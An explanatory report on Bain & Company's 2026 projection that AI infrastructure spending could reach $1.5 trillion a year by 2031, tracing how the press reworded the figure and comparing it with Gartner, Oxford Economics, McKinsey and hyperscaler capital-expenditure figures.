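# The October 2026 estimate of AI spending approaching $1.5 trillion a year

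## What was reported in October 2026 and where the figure comes from

In early October 2026 the technology press reported that spending on artificial intelligence was heading toward $1.5 trillion a year. The figure comes from a projection by Bain & Company, a management consultancy, that the world could be spending that much annually on AI infrastructure by 2031. It covers the data centers, chips, memory, networking and power equipment that AI runs on, but not software or services. Bain's closest comparable figure for 2026 is about half as large.

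Companies have to pay for a data center before customers can pay for anything that runs in it, so some gap between spending and sales is normal. In 2026, people worried about the size of the gap and whether sales would catch up before the money ran short. Bain compares the $1.5 trillion in yearly spending with $6 trillion, the yearly revenue it thinks would justify spending on that scale. Much of the confusion in the press coverage comes from losing track of what each figure measures and which year it applies to.

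### From TechRadar back to Bain

On October 4, 2026, the technology site TechRadar published Efosa Udinmwen's *Generate $6 trillion in annual revenue or face a major collapse* (2026). TechRadar used that title for Apple News, "AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year, creating a huge revenue gap" for social media, and a third title, about data center buildouts that "require $6 trillion by 2031", for browser tabs and search results. None of the three mentions Bain, but TechRadar listed the consultancy among the article's tags, which is enough to find the source.

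The source is Bain's *Technology Report 2026* (2026), which the firm released on Tuesday, September 29, five days before TechRadar's article. Most journalists used the series' longer name, as Business Standard did in *Bain* (2026), which called it the seventh annual Global Technology Report. The spending figure comes from one chapter, Quinn's *New Innovation Is Required to Fund AI’s $6 Trillion Buildout* (2026), which Bain's website credits to Tatum Quinn. The press instead quoted David Crawford, chairman of Bain's technology, media and telecommunications practice, who signed the introduction to the whole report. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *咨询巨头贝恩敲响警钟* (2026), named Crawford as the report's main author, so the estimate may appear under either name.

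In *Bain Capital Brainstorms Where The AI Revenue’s Gonna Come From*, Talking Points Memo credited the study to Bain Capital instead of Bain & Company. Bain Capital is a separate investment firm that partners of Bain & Company founded in 1984. The error matters because an investment firm may have a financial stake in whether AI is profitable, whereas a consultancy earns fees for advice.

Bain published an earlier estimate in September 2025 with its sixth report. Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) is the press release, which concerns the data centers of 2030. Bain's *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), the chapter behind it, put the spending needed at $500 billion a year. Within twelve months, Bain tripled the spending figure to $1.5 trillion and the revenue figure from $2 trillion to $6 trillion, while moving the target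 year back by only one. The two spending figures don't cover exactly the same things, since the 2025 one covers new data centers and the 2026 one adds upgrades to existing equipment. Even so, an estimate that can triple in a year should be cited with its edition. The estimated annual shortfall grew even faster, from $800 billion in the 2025 edition to $4.2 trillion in the 2026 one.

### What Bain sells

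Bain advises companies on strategy, including technology firms and the investment funds that buy and sell them. Its free reports show potential clients what it knows and what they might want help with. Three weeks before the September technology report, it published Toner's *AI Will Shift $4.7 Trillion in Profits. What’s Your Stake?* (2026), which told executives that the more conviction they had about their own sector, the faster their company could build a lead. In April, its press release *Companies want AI, data, cloud, and security integration* (2026) urged technology services firms to "bet big on AI". Crawford's introduction to the September report similarly calls AI "the most consequential technology of our lifetimes" and argues that the advantage now goes to whoever can put it to work fastest.

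Bain gains if executives believe that AI is very large, urgent and difficult. It is less clear whether that interest would push the $1.5 trillion estimate up or down. A shortfall of more than $4 trillion is unwelcome news for clients who are building data centers, but Bain's remedy is a wave of new products and lines of business, which companies hire consultants to plan. The urgency deserves more skepticism than the arithmetic, which anyone can redo. In a notice in its *Global Technology Report 2025* (2025), Bain told readers not to treat its projections as "definitive forecasts" or use them for investment purposes.

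### The argument and its terms

*AI needs $6tn a year by 2031* (Dina, 2026) gives the fullest English account of Bain's reasoning. Yearly spending on AI infrastructure could reach $1.5 trillion by 2031. Bain assumes, based on the record of cloud providers, that this spending will be about 25% of the industry's revenue, so the industry would need revenue of nearly $6 trillion a year. Existing kinds of AI product could bring in $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion by then. Even at the top of that range, the industry would be $4.2 trillion short, and Bain argues that the rest must come from products and markets that are new or barely started.

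*Revenue* is the money a company takes in from sales, and *profit* is what remains after costs. *Capital expenditure*, or capex, is money spent on things that last for years, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. It excludes running costs such as wages and electricity. Accountants spread the price of a new data center over its years of use, a practice called *depreciation*, rather than subtracting it all from profit in the year the company pays for it. A company with revenue of $100 billion and capex of $25 billion has a *capital intensity* (capex divided by revenue) of 25%, but it may be highly profitable or making large losses, depending on its other costs and on what it built in earlier years.

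A *hyperscaler* is a company that runs very large data centers. Bain uses the term for Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, and estimates that the five could spend $780 billion on capital expenditure in 2026, nearly five times what they spent three years earlier. This is the 2026 figure closest to the $1.5 trillion, but it covers only five companies, and Kobie (2026) pointed out in *Here's how AI could pay for itself* that some of the money goes to things other than AI.

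The industry measures the size of data centers in *gigawatts* (GW), or billions of watts, because the electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run. Kobie puts Meta's Prometheus data center at 600 megawatts, or 0.6 GW. *贝恩最新研究：AI基建狂潮须6万亿美元年收入托底* (金融界, 2026) reports that Bain expects the largest sites to reach 9 GW by the end of 2030.

The remaining term, *run rate*, which AI companies often use when they announce sales, is the revenue of a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. A company that sold $3 billion of services last quarter has a run rate of $12 billion, even if it took in only $7 billion over the past twelve months. A fast-growing company's run rate is higher than its revenue for the past year, and the company will reach that figure over the next year only if sales hold up.

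Figures for AI spending and sales also differ in kind. A measured figure adds up what companies have already spent or earned, usually from their accounts. A forecast states what somebody expects, and events will show whether it was right. A required figure is the amount of sales needed to support a given level of spending, assuming a certain ratio of spending to sales. Bain's $6 trillion for 2031 is a required figure, calculated from spending of $1.5 trillion a year and a ratio of 25%. Its forecast of sales from existing kinds of product is less than a third of that. Actual sales of $3 trillion in 2031 would not prove the $6 trillion wrong, because it depends only on the $1.5 trillion and the 25%.

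| Bain's figure | Year | Kind | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $780 billion | 2026 | Estimate for a year still under way | Capex of five hyperscalers, for AI and other purposes |
| $1.5 trillion | By 2031 | Forecast | Yearly spending on AI infrastructure |
| $1.2–1.8 trillion | By 2031 | Forecast | Yearly revenue from existing kinds of AI product |
| $6 trillion | By 2031 | Required | Yearly revenue at which that spending would be about 25% of sales |
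| $4.2 trillion | By 2031 | Required minus forecast | Revenue gap, using the top of the forecast range |

Not one of the five is a measurement, and only the first concerns 2026.

### How "could reach" became "racing toward"

The first reports presented the figure as a possibility for 2031. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, put Bloomberg's story, *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026), on its website within an hour of the publication time on Bain's page. According to the photo caption, yearly global spending "may reach as much as $1.5 trillion by 2031", which makes the figure a maximum. Dina and Business Standard wrote "could reach" the same day and also gave the year. On October 2, Cooter's *$6T in annual AI revenue needed to pay off data center investments* (2026) still included both the conditional wording and the year.

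On October 1, Kobie wrote that annual spending "will top" $1.5 trillion by 2031. This kept Bain's year but changed a level that spending could reach into one that it will exceed. TechRadar's social media headline three days later departed further from Bain's wording by omitting the year, referring to "AI spending" instead of AI infrastructure, and using the present tense where Bain had written "could".

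The headline is literally defensible. Bain estimates that hyperscaler capex has risen nearly fivefold in three years, and spending that is racing toward a number has not yet reached it. But a reader who sees only the headline cannot tell whether spending will get there in three months or five years. Someone who repeats it from memory as "AI spending of $1.5 trillion a year" drops the last sign that the figure lies in the future. That version would sound plausible because a similar total for 2026 was already in circulation. Kobie cites the research firm Gartner for AI spending of more than $1 trillion that year, on a wider definition than Bain's, and someone who half remembers that number could take $1.5 trillion for an update of it.

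At least one publication made this mistake with another of Bain's figures. The page summary for Open Magazine's *AI Needs $6 Trillion in Annual Revenue by 2031* described the estimate as a gap between future needs and "today’s $1.2–$1.8 trillion in AI revenue", but Bain's range is a forecast for 2031. The word "existing" probably caused the error, since Bain was writing about the money that products existing now could bring in later. The summary Open Magazine wrote for sharing correctly says that existing applications "could deliver" the sum.

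*Just how big is $6 trillion?* (Jassem, 2026) also misdescribed the $6 trillion, presenting it as what AI companies will need "to cover their costs". Bain calculated the sales at which capex would be about a quarter of revenue. That is not a break-even point, because a company might cover its costs with lower sales or fail to cover them with higher sales.

TechRadar's browser headline and The National's headline leave out "a year", which makes the $6 trillion required by 2031 read like a one-time bill. Bain's own chapter title, "AI's $6 Trillion Buildout", also omits it and sounds like the price of the building work. The title is especially easy to misread because, as Dina reports, Bain's data center model projects a similar amount of spending on new capacity by 2030, $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion. That is a total over several years, whereas the $6 trillion in the title is annual revenue.

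TechRadar's Apple News title also states that AI data center costs "are doubling every 12 months", which differs from the source in two more ways. Bain gives a range of about 12 to 16 months, taken from the research group Epoch AI, and applies it to the size and cost of the largest AI data centers. Over five years, a cost that doubles every 12 months grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every 16 months grows about 13-fold.

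The "major collapse" is the other departure from Bain's report. 金融界's long account of the report describes a more modest danger, a risk to financing if demand does not arrive in time to support the investment. Kobie read Bain as arguing, with caveats, that AI can earn enough to cover its cost, and her headline was about how AI could pay for itself. Her article ran in ITPro, which has the same publisher as TechRadar, Future. Within four days, the two sites used the same Bain chapter to give readers opposite ideas of how the spending would turn out.

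## What the $1.5 trillion counts and how it differs from similar figures

Bain's $1.5 trillion is what the owners of AI infrastructure could pay for buildings and equipment a year by 2031. The research firm Gartner has published two similar figures that cover different spending. In September 2025, Gartner (2025) put all AI spending for that year at nearly $1.5 trillion, and in November 2026 it put AI infrastructure alone slightly above that level for 2026. Gartner counts smartphones and cloud rental, which Bain leaves out, and lists no category for buildings, which Bain includes. Gartner's 2026 figure therefore doesn't show that spending reached Bain's 2031 level five years early.

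### What Bain includes

Dina, Business Standard and 金融界 say in nearly the same words that Bain's figure covers new data centers, additional computing capacity, and upgrades to the chips, memory and networking equipment in existing data centers.

The $1.5 trillion includes chips for both new and existing data centers. Most are GPUs (graphics processing units), which suit AI because they do many simple calculations at once. A company that replaces three-year-old GPUs with new ones adds to the total without adding a building. Bain's separate projection of $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion by 2030 is narrower, since it covers only new capacity. Because the $1.5 trillion includes upgrades, part of the yearly spending would continue even if nobody started another data center.

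The figure also includes the data centers themselves. The phrase in 金融界 translates as "newly built data center infrastructure", which would normally cover cooling, wiring and backup power as well as the building.

The $1.5 trillion excludes software. None of the three accounts lists it, and including it would make little sense because Bain compares the spending with the AI industry's revenue, much of which comes from software sales. For example, a law firm's payment for an AI assistant counts toward the $6 trillion, while the servers that run the assistant count toward the $1.5 trillion.

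The estimate excludes services for the same reason, both the work of consultants who install AI systems and the computing power that cloud companies rent out. If an AI developer rents chips from a cloud company, the rent is revenue for the cloud company and a running cost for the developer. Only the cloud company's purchase of the chips is capital expenditure. Because it excludes running costs, the $1.5 trillion is well below the total the industry would spend on developing and running AI in 2031.

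### Power plants, land, leases and other computing

The published accounts do not make clear how much electrical infrastructure Bain counts. It presumably includes transformers and backup generators, since they are on the data center's own site, but it is less clear whether it includes power plants. 金融界 begins by mentioning the data centers, chips, networks and "power systems" whose construction the $6 trillion in revenue would justify, but its list of what the $1.5 trillion covers omits power systems.

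Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* (2026) prices the parts separately, which gives an idea of how much new power supply could add to Bain's figure. Each GPU costs $80,500, including its share of the server, and draws 3,000 watts. Goldman assumes that a data center needs 1.2 watts for every watt that reaches the computers, mainly because of cooling, so each GPU requires 3.6 kilowatts of supply. At Goldman's price of $2,500 per kilowatt, new power adds $9,000 per GPU. The data center, at $15 million per megawatt, adds $45,000 to $54,000, depending on whether the megawatts include the cooling load. New power supply would then make up 6% to 7% of the total. If Bain left it out entirely, and Goldman's prices applied in 2031, including it would add roughly $100 billion a year to the $1.5 trillion. The true addition would probably be smaller, because replacing chips at an existing site does not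 always require more electricity.

Neither land nor leases appear in any of the accounts. Leases could matter more, because hyperscalers rent some of their data centers from developers and some chips from neoclouds, newer cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. If Bain added up the cost of everything built worldwide, it does not matter whether a building is owned or rented. If it started from the capital expenditure of the largest technology companies, it could have missed some buildings that those companies rent.

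Bain's model may cover everything data centers do, including storing photographs, processing card payments and streaming films, as well as running AI. The text of Bain's *AI Data Center Forecast* (June 2026) refers to a "global data center forecast through 2030". Dina likewise reports that the nearly 150 GW of new capacity in the model would almost triple global capacity, which seems to mean data centers of every kind. If the $1.5 trillion includes ordinary computing, AI's share of the spending is lower. The revenue needed to support that spending would also include existing sales of ordinary cloud services, so the revenue gap would look less alarming.

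### Gartner's total for 2025

Gartner published its forecast of nearly $1.5 trillion ($1,478.6 billion) on September 17, 2025, a little over a year before the TechRadar article. More than two-thirds of that total is spending that Bain's description does not include.

| Gartner's category | 2025, billions of dollars | Within Bain's description? |
|---|---|---|
| Smartphones with generative AI | 298.2 | No |
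| AI services | 282.6 | No |
| AI-optimized servers | 267.5 | Yes |
| AI chips | 209.2 | Yes, if they go into data centers |
| AI application software | 172.0 | No |
| AI infrastructure software | 126.2 | No |
| AI personal computers | 90.4 | No |
| Rented AI computing | 18.3 | No |
| Generative AI models | 14.2 | No |
| Total | 1,478.6 | |

Smartphones are the largest item, at a fifth of the total. Gartner does not explain how much of a phone's price it attributes to AI, but it probably counts the full price, because phones rank ahead of servers. If so, someone who replaces a broken phone with a new model that can summarize messages would add several hundred dollars to worldwide AI spending, even if they never used the feature.

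Servers and chips, which together come to $477 billion, are the part of Gartner's total that resembles Bain's figure, though Bain would also count buildings, cooling and electrical equipment.

Gartner has since replaced its forecast of $1.5 trillion for 2025. In January 2026, Gartner (2026) used new categories and put 2025 spending at $1.757 trillion, $279 billion more than it had estimated four months earlier. More than half of the increase came from AI services, which rose from $283 billion to $439 billion. By September 2026 the 2025 figure appeared to have risen again, to about $1.8 trillion. That amount is implied by the forecast Kitson (2026) reported in *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*, which put 2026 spending at $2.7 trillion.

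### Gartner's forecasts for 2026 and 2027

Gartner forecast total AI spending for 2026 at least five times. In September 2025 it expected $2.02 trillion. It raised this to $2.52 trillion in January, and in May Gartner (2026) raised it to $2.59 trillion. Kitson reported the September 2026 forecast as $2.7 trillion, and Gartner's November 12 forecast was $2.746 trillion.

The November forecast also put 2027 spending at $4.05 trillion. IT之家's *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (2026), from a Chinese technology site, reproduces the full table in units of 100 million dollars, so its figure of 15,630 for 2026 infrastructure is $1.563 trillion. EconoTimes' *Gartner Forecasts Global AI Spending Will Reach $4.05 Trillion in 2027* (2026) gives the same amounts in English for the main categories.

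| Category, billions of dollars | 2026, as of January | 2026, as of May | 2026, as of November | 2027, as of November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 1,366 | 1,432 | 1,563 | 2,397 |
| AI services | 589 | 586 | 576 | 746 |
| AI software | 452 | 453 | 458 | 649 |
| AI cybersecurity | 51 | 51 | 51 | 86 |
| Data science and machine learning platforms | 31 | 30 | 26 | 35 |
| AI models | 26 | 33 | 28 | 51 |
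| AI agents and assistants | not listed | not listed | 30 | 67 |
| Application development platforms | 8 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| AI data | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 2,528 | 2,596 | 2,746 | 4,050 |

Infrastructure accounts for about 90% of the increase in Gartner's 2026 total between January and November. Over the same months, Gartner slightly lowered its forecast for services and hardly changed its forecast for software. Its total for 2027 rose much more, from $3.34 trillion in January to $3.49 trillion in May and $4.05 trillion in November, and infrastructure again accounted for about 90% of the increase.

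Some of that increase comes from higher prices. In November, Gartner expected spending on AI servers to rise from $527.6 billion in 2026 to $957.2 billion in 2027, and attributed part of the growth to "memflation", the rising price of the memory in each server. Spending on infrastructure can therefore rise faster than the amount of computing it buys.

Kitson reports that Gartner also changed its categories in September, when it separated general-purpose AI agents and assistants from software and began to count those that consumers use. An agent here is a program that carries out tasks with some independence. The November table lists agents and assistants on their own line, at $30 billion for 2026. Part of the difference between the May and November totals may therefore be spending that Gartner did not count before.

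Growth rates are even harder to compare across editions. Between May and September, Gartner raised its 2026 growth forecast for AI models from 110% to 117%, but its 2026 spending figure fell from $33 billion in May to $28 billion in November. Unless Gartner revised the growth rate again in the autumn, it must have cut its figure for 2025, which makes growth from that year look faster. *AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year* (Shepherd, 2026) lists spending on agents and assistants as growing 123% in 2027, more than twice as fast as infrastructure, but the increase is $37 billion, compared with $834 billion for infrastructure.

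### The same words, "AI infrastructure", in both forecasts

Gartner's figure for AI infrastructure is the easiest of its figures to confuse with Bain's. Gartner puts it at $1.563 trillion for 2026 and $2.4 trillion for 2027. The 2027 figure is 60% more than Bain thinks the world could be spending in 2031. If both firms defined AI infrastructure the same way, at least one of their forecasts would be badly wrong.

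In May, Gartner said its infrastructure category included AI-optimized servers, rented AI computing, network equipment, AI chips and "devices". Gartner does not define "devices" in its releases, but the amounts suggest that the term includes phones and personal computers. In its September 2025 table, Gartner put 2025 spending at $495 billion for servers, chips and rented computing, and $389 billion for phones and PCs. When it merged its hardware categories in January, it put AI infrastructure spending for 2025 at $965 billion. If that total excluded phones and PCs, Gartner's figure for everything else would have had to nearly double in four months, and adding network equipment seems unlikely to explain that.

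Gartner's 2025 release forecast $538 billion in spending on AI phones and PCs for 2026. If that forecast still held in November, these devices would make up about a third of the $1.563 trillion, and servers another third. The rest would be chips, network equipment and cloud rental, and Bain would exclude the rental. Subtracting the devices and rental leaves perhaps $1 trillion at most, before adding buildings, which have no line in Gartner's figures. This estimate is rough because it combines two forecasts made 14 months apart, but it removes the apparent contradiction between Gartner and Bain.

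### Double counting

Another reason not to compare these totals directly is that the same dollar can appear several times in one total. Suppose a chipmaker sells a chip for $60 to a manufacturer, which builds it into a server and sells the server to a cloud company for $100. The cloud company rents the server for $150 to a software company, which runs a program on it and sells the program to a customer for $200.

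The four sales add up to $510, but the only money from outside the supply chain is the $200 the customer paid. The four companies split that $200. The chipmaker gets $60, the server manufacturer keeps $40 after paying for the chip, and the cloud company and the software company keep $50 each. The $510 is larger because the chipmaker's $60 is part of all four prices, the manufacturer's $40 is part of three, and the cloud company's $50 is part of two. Adding up sales at several stages of one supply chain is called double counting, even when some of the money is counted more than twice.

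A capital expenditure figure for the same chain would be $100, the price the cloud company paid for the server. A journalist could reasonably describe $510, $200 or $100 as "AI spending", but it would be a mistake to compare one company's $510 with another's $100. Revenue can also be counted in different ways. If someone adds the cloud company's $150 and the software company's $200 to get industry revenue of $350, the $100 server appears to be 29% of revenue, but it is 50% of the $200 the customer paid.

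Gartner's September 2025 table has a separate line for each stage of the example: chips, servers, rented computing and software. The nine lines add up exactly to the total, so Gartner did not subtract any overlap at the end. It may have removed overlap within the lines, for instance by leaving chips already counted inside servers out of the chip category. Gartner does not address this in that release or in those of January, May and November 2026. The full forecasts, which Gartner offers to clients, may explain the method.

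The published numbers set an upper limit on double counting for chips alone. If every chip in the $209 billion line were also counted in a server, PC or phone on another line, the 2025 total would be about 16% too high. Any overlap between software and the computing that software companies rent would add to that, but the table gives no way to estimate it. Since January, Gartner has published chips, servers and rented computing as one sum, which makes overlap harder to estimate. The $1.563 trillion for 2026 could include the price of the same chip three times, or it could contain no overlap.

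The figures include a server's full price in the year it is sold, then the rent customers pay over the several years they use it. A total for 2026 can therefore include rent on servers whose price was already in the total for 2024.

Bain's figure should be less affected by this problem, because the final owner of a server buys it only once. The items it counts don't obviously overlap either, since chips for new capacity are separate from chips that replace old ones.

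### How far a narrower definition lowers the total

Oxford Economics, in *The AI share of enterprise tech budgets is set to rise sharply* (2026), put AI spending in 2025 at $340 billion. That is less than a quarter of Gartner's original total for that year and less than a fifth of its revised total.

The difference comes mainly from whose spending each firm counts. Oxford Economics, a forecasting company, estimates how much of enterprises' technology budgets goes to AI, across IT services, software, cloud computing and hardware. Those budgets don't include phones bought for private use, and may not include much of the spending on data centers. Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock said in the company's May release that technology companies and hyperscalers had so far driven most AI spending, and that other enterprises had "yet to really flex their spending potential". A count that concentrates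 on those other enterprises would therefore be small.

Oxford Economics puts AI at under 4% of enterprise technology spending in 2025, which implies a total of more than $8.5 trillion. Gartner defines technology spending more narrowly. Talking Points Memo cites its forecast of just under $6.4 trillion for worldwide IT spending in 2026, including devices, hardware, software and services. Gartner's AI total for 2026 would be more than 40% of that. The two percentages do not show a tenfold rise in a year, because Oxford Economics uses a smaller figure for AI spending and a larger one for technology spending than Gartner does.

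The different definitions also produce very different forecasts. Oxford Economics expects AI spending to reach around $3 trillion by 2035, but Gartner's total would pass that level in 2027.

### Totals over several years

On October 15, eleven days after its article on the Bain estimate, TechRadar published another article with the same number. In *AI has a $2.5 trillion problem*, Collins (2026) asked what it would take to earn back the money already spent. The article's summary line put the cost of AI infrastructure at "$1.5 trillion so far", which is a running total of past spending, whereas the earlier article was about one future year. A regular reader of the site could easily have confused the two figures.

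Collins's number also differs in scope from Gartner's. Gartner's infrastructure figures for 2025 and 2026 alone add up to about $2.5 trillion, so Collins's total of $1.5 trillion for all years to October 2026 must leave out much of what Gartner counts. It probably leaves out phones and cloud rental.

Forecasts of data center construction are also often totals over several years. The consultancy McKinsey set out three scenarios for AI-related data centers up to 2030, with capital expenditure of $3.7 trillion, $5.2 trillion or $7.9 trillion depending on how fast demand grows. The middle total is about $1 trillion a year when spread evenly over five years, which is less than Bain's annual figure of $1.5 trillion.

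| Source | Amount | Year or period | Scope | Yearly or cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bain, September 2026 | $1.5 trillion | By 2031 | New data centers, computing capacity and upgrades to installed equipment | Yearly, forecast |
| Gartner, September 2025 | $1.479 trillion | 2025 | All AI spending, including $298 billion of smartphones | Yearly, forecast that Gartner later replaced |
| Gartner, November 2026 | $1.563 trillion | 2026 | AI servers, chips, network equipment, cloud rental and devices | Yearly, forecast |
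| Collins, October 2026 | $1.5 trillion | Up to October 2026 | AI infrastructure, boundary not given | Cumulative, past spending |
| Gartner, November 2026 | $2.746 trillion | 2026 | All AI spending | Yearly, forecast |
| Gartner, November 2026 | $4.05 trillion | 2027 | All AI spending | Yearly, forecast |
| Oxford Economics, May 2026 | $340 billion | 2025 | AI's share of enterprise technology budgets | Yearly, estimate |
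| Bain, as reported by Dina | $5–6.5 trillion | By 2030 | Nearly 150 GW of new data center capacity | Cumulative, forecast |
| McKinsey | $3.7–7.9 trillion | By 2030 | AI-related data centers | Cumulative, three scenarios |

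## How the projection is built and how it compares with spending in 2026

Forecasters usually estimate data center spending from power capacity. They project how many gigawatts of new capacity companies will open, multiply that by the cost of building and equipping one gigawatt, and add the cost of replacing old equipment in existing data centers. If companies opened 30 GW in a year at $35 billion per GW and spent another $300 billion on replacements, the total would be $1.35 trillion.

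Press accounts of Bain's report include its figures for new capacity but none for replacements. Dina reports nearly 150 GW of new capacity by 2030 for $5 trillion to $6.5 trillion, or $33 billion to $43 billion per GW. Spread evenly over five years, that is 30 GW and $1 trillion to $1.3 trillion a year. If companies kept spending at that rate on new capacity in 2031, $200 billion to $500 billion of the $1.5 trillion would be left for upgrades.

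Bain says the 150 GW would almost triple the world's capacity, so it must be starting from a little over 75 GW and ending near 230 GW. T&D World's *Forecasts Predict More Disciplined Growth Ahead for Data Centers* describes a lower, earlier Bain baseline of 163 GW in total by 2030, double the level at the time, or about 80 GW of new capacity. Part of the increase may come from a change of scenario. Bain describes its method as "bottom-up scenario modeling", which means adding up demand from its parts under several sets of assumptions. The 163 GW came from a scenario with sustained AI demand and moderate delays, but the accounts of the September report do not name the scenario behind the 150 GW.

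### What a gigawatt costs

The price of a gigawatt (GW) depends on whether the forecaster counts only the power that reaches the servers or all the power supplied to the site, part of which runs the cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical cost of a large AI data center at $44 billion per GW of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and the other $14 billion pays for the building, mechanical and electrical equipment, construction labor and land. The full cost is closer to $30 billion per GW of total site power.

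Other estimates are similar. The Goldman Sachs component prices in the previous section imply $42 billion to $45 billion per GW of server power, excluding new power plants. In its *2026 Global Data Center Outlook*, the property services firm JLL expects data centers to need up to $3 trillion by 2030 for roughly 100 GW of new capacity, or $30 billion per GW, of which $12 billion is real estate. JLL's figure covers all kinds of data centers, including many with cheaper equipment than AI requires.

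According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, the research firm Bernstein attributes close to a third of the total cost to mechanical and electrical systems. Generators and turbines account for about 6% of the total, transformers 5%, backup power supplies 4% and cooling 4%. Bernstein also estimates that chip factories receive $1.1 billion per GW, or 2.5% to 3% of the total, which implies a full cost of $37 billion to $44 billion per GW.

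| Source | Cost per GW | Type of power | Division of the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bain (implied) | $33–43 billion | Not stated | Not stated |
| Epoch AI | $44 billion | Servers only | $30 billion computing hardware, $14 billion everything else |
| Epoch AI | About $30 billion | Whole site | Not stated |
| Goldman Sachs (implied) | $42–45 billion | Servers only | $27 billion servers, $15–18 billion data center |
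| JLL (implied) | Up to $30 billion | Not stated | $12 billion real estate, the rest mostly equipment |
| Bernstein (implied) | $37–44 billion | Not stated | Close to a third mechanical and electrical |

Bain's price per GW is therefore ordinary for an AI data center. It would be high for a mixture of AI and conventional data centers, which Bain's model may cover. Costs could also exceed the estimates if developers have to supply their own electricity. In a later cost model, Epoch AI includes substations but assumes that all the power comes from the grid, and notes that generating it on site would probably make the facility more expensive.

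Replacement costs depend mainly on how long companies keep their chips. Google generally assumes useful lives of six years for servers and networking equipment and seven to 40 years for data centers, according to a company statement quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of company spending. On a six-year cycle, companies would replace their 2025 purchases in 2031. IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025) implies that the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure was about $440 billion in 2025, and estimates that roughly 75% of their 2026 spending is for AI. If the AI share was the same in 2025, and 65% of the AI spending went on servers and networking, as at Google in the third quarter of 2026, replacing that equipment at the same price would cost about $215 billion.

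On a four-year cycle, companies would instead be replacing their 2027 purchases. Fitzgerald thinks Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta will probably spend $1 trillion together that year, and the same arithmetic then gives about $490 billion. These results almost exactly span the $200 billion to $500 billion that Bain's figures leave for upgrades. The match is partly luck, since the calculation covers only a handful of companies and ignores changes in chip prices. But Bain's allowance is at least plausible, and the lifespan of the chips could change it by hundreds of billions of dollars. Equipment lifespan also affects the cost of owning and running a 1 GW data center, which Epoch AI puts at $8.5 billion a year. That cost rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to $7 billion if it lasts seven.

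### Why the largest data centers grow faster than total spending

Bain supports its projection with Epoch AI's finding that the largest sites double in size and cost every 12 to 16 months, which is equivalent to growth of 68% to 100% a year. Epoch AI also reported some faster rates in 2026. In June, it reported that the record for computing capacity had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI data centers* includes a September finding that the record for power capacity at one site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

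If total spending doubled every 12 to 16 months from $780 billion in 2026, it would reach $10 trillion to $25 trillion a year by 2031. Bain does not expect anything close to that, and there are good reasons why a record can grow faster than total spending.

Companies can concentrate their capacity at fewer, larger sites. A company that builds one 1 GW data center instead of ten 100 MW ones makes its largest site ten times as big without adding any total capacity. Companies have a reason to do this because, as Epoch notes, more capacity at one site makes it easier to train more capable models. But in its June forecast, Bain expected a fairly small number of campuses of 1 GW or more to be enough for training the most advanced models, while smaller, more scattered data centers could handle much of the demand from users running models.

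Computing capacity also grows faster than power use or cost, because each generation of chips does more work per watt. A seven-month doubling in computing capacity is therefore a poor measure of how fast spending is rising.

Bain expects the largest sites to grow at a rate near the slow end of the range it cites. According to 金融界, Bain puts the leading data centers at close to 1 GW now and expects many to approach 2 GW by 2027, on the way to the 9 GW maximum at the end of 2030. Growing from 1 GW to 9 GW in a little over four years means doubling about every 16 months. At Bain's implied price, a 9 GW campus would cost $300 billion to $390 billion but would be only 6% of the 150 GW that Bain expects companies to add. The Epoch data shows that companies can build very large sites quickly, but not how many they will build, which the $1.5 trillion estimate depends on.

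### What the five hyperscalers are spending in 2026

The companies' own reports are a more reliable starting point. The companies publish their capital expenditure every quarter, and most also give guidance, a forecast of their full-year spending. Fitzgerald compiled most of the figures below on October 30, 2026, after the third-quarter results.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026, billions of dollars | Growth from a year earlier | Guidance for 2026, billions of dollars | Outlook for 2027 |
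|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | 118% | About 220 | "meaningfully more" |
| Google | 51.4 | 114% | 195–205 | "increase significantly" |
| Microsoft | About 45 (implied) | About 30% (implied) | 170 | No amount given |
| Meta | 34.9 | 80% | 135–145 | No amount given |
| Four companies | Over 210 | 84% | 720–740 | $1 trillion "seems likely" (Fitzgerald) |
| Oracle | Not in the tally | Not in the tally | 40–60 (implied by Bain's total) | Not in the tally |

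EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026) gives the same guidance for the four. Microsoft's quarterly figure is Fitzgerald's total minus the other three companies' figures. Oracle's spending is harder to add to the rest because its quarters do not match the calendar. If Bain's $780 billion for all five is right, Oracle's share is $40 billion to $60 billion.

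The four had spent more than $515 billion by the end of September. To meet their guidance, they need to spend another $205 billion to $225 billion in the fourth quarter, about as much as in the third. Bain's estimate for the year is therefore close to what the companies expect, and a little higher than other estimates from the summer. Axios' *Wall Street is raining unprecedented cash on the hyperscalers* (2026) reported in June that the five expected to spend about $750 billion in 2026, and FactSet (2026) put their total for the 2026 fiscal year above $690 billion.

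Spending also rose during the year. At the third quarter's rate, the four companies would spend $840 billion a year, more than Bain's 2026 estimate for five companies.

### How much of the spending is for AI, and who else is spending

Only part of this money goes to AI. At Amazon, for example, the cloud division, AWS, accounted for $51.1 billion of third-quarter capital expenditure, and more than a third of the total went to the rest of the company, including its shops and deliveries. AWS also runs a great deal of ordinary cloud computing. If AI infrastructure's share is 75%, as IEEE ComSoc estimated in December 2025, it would be about $585 billion of the $780 billion. That share may have changed, because the estimate applied to an expected total of only $600 billion.

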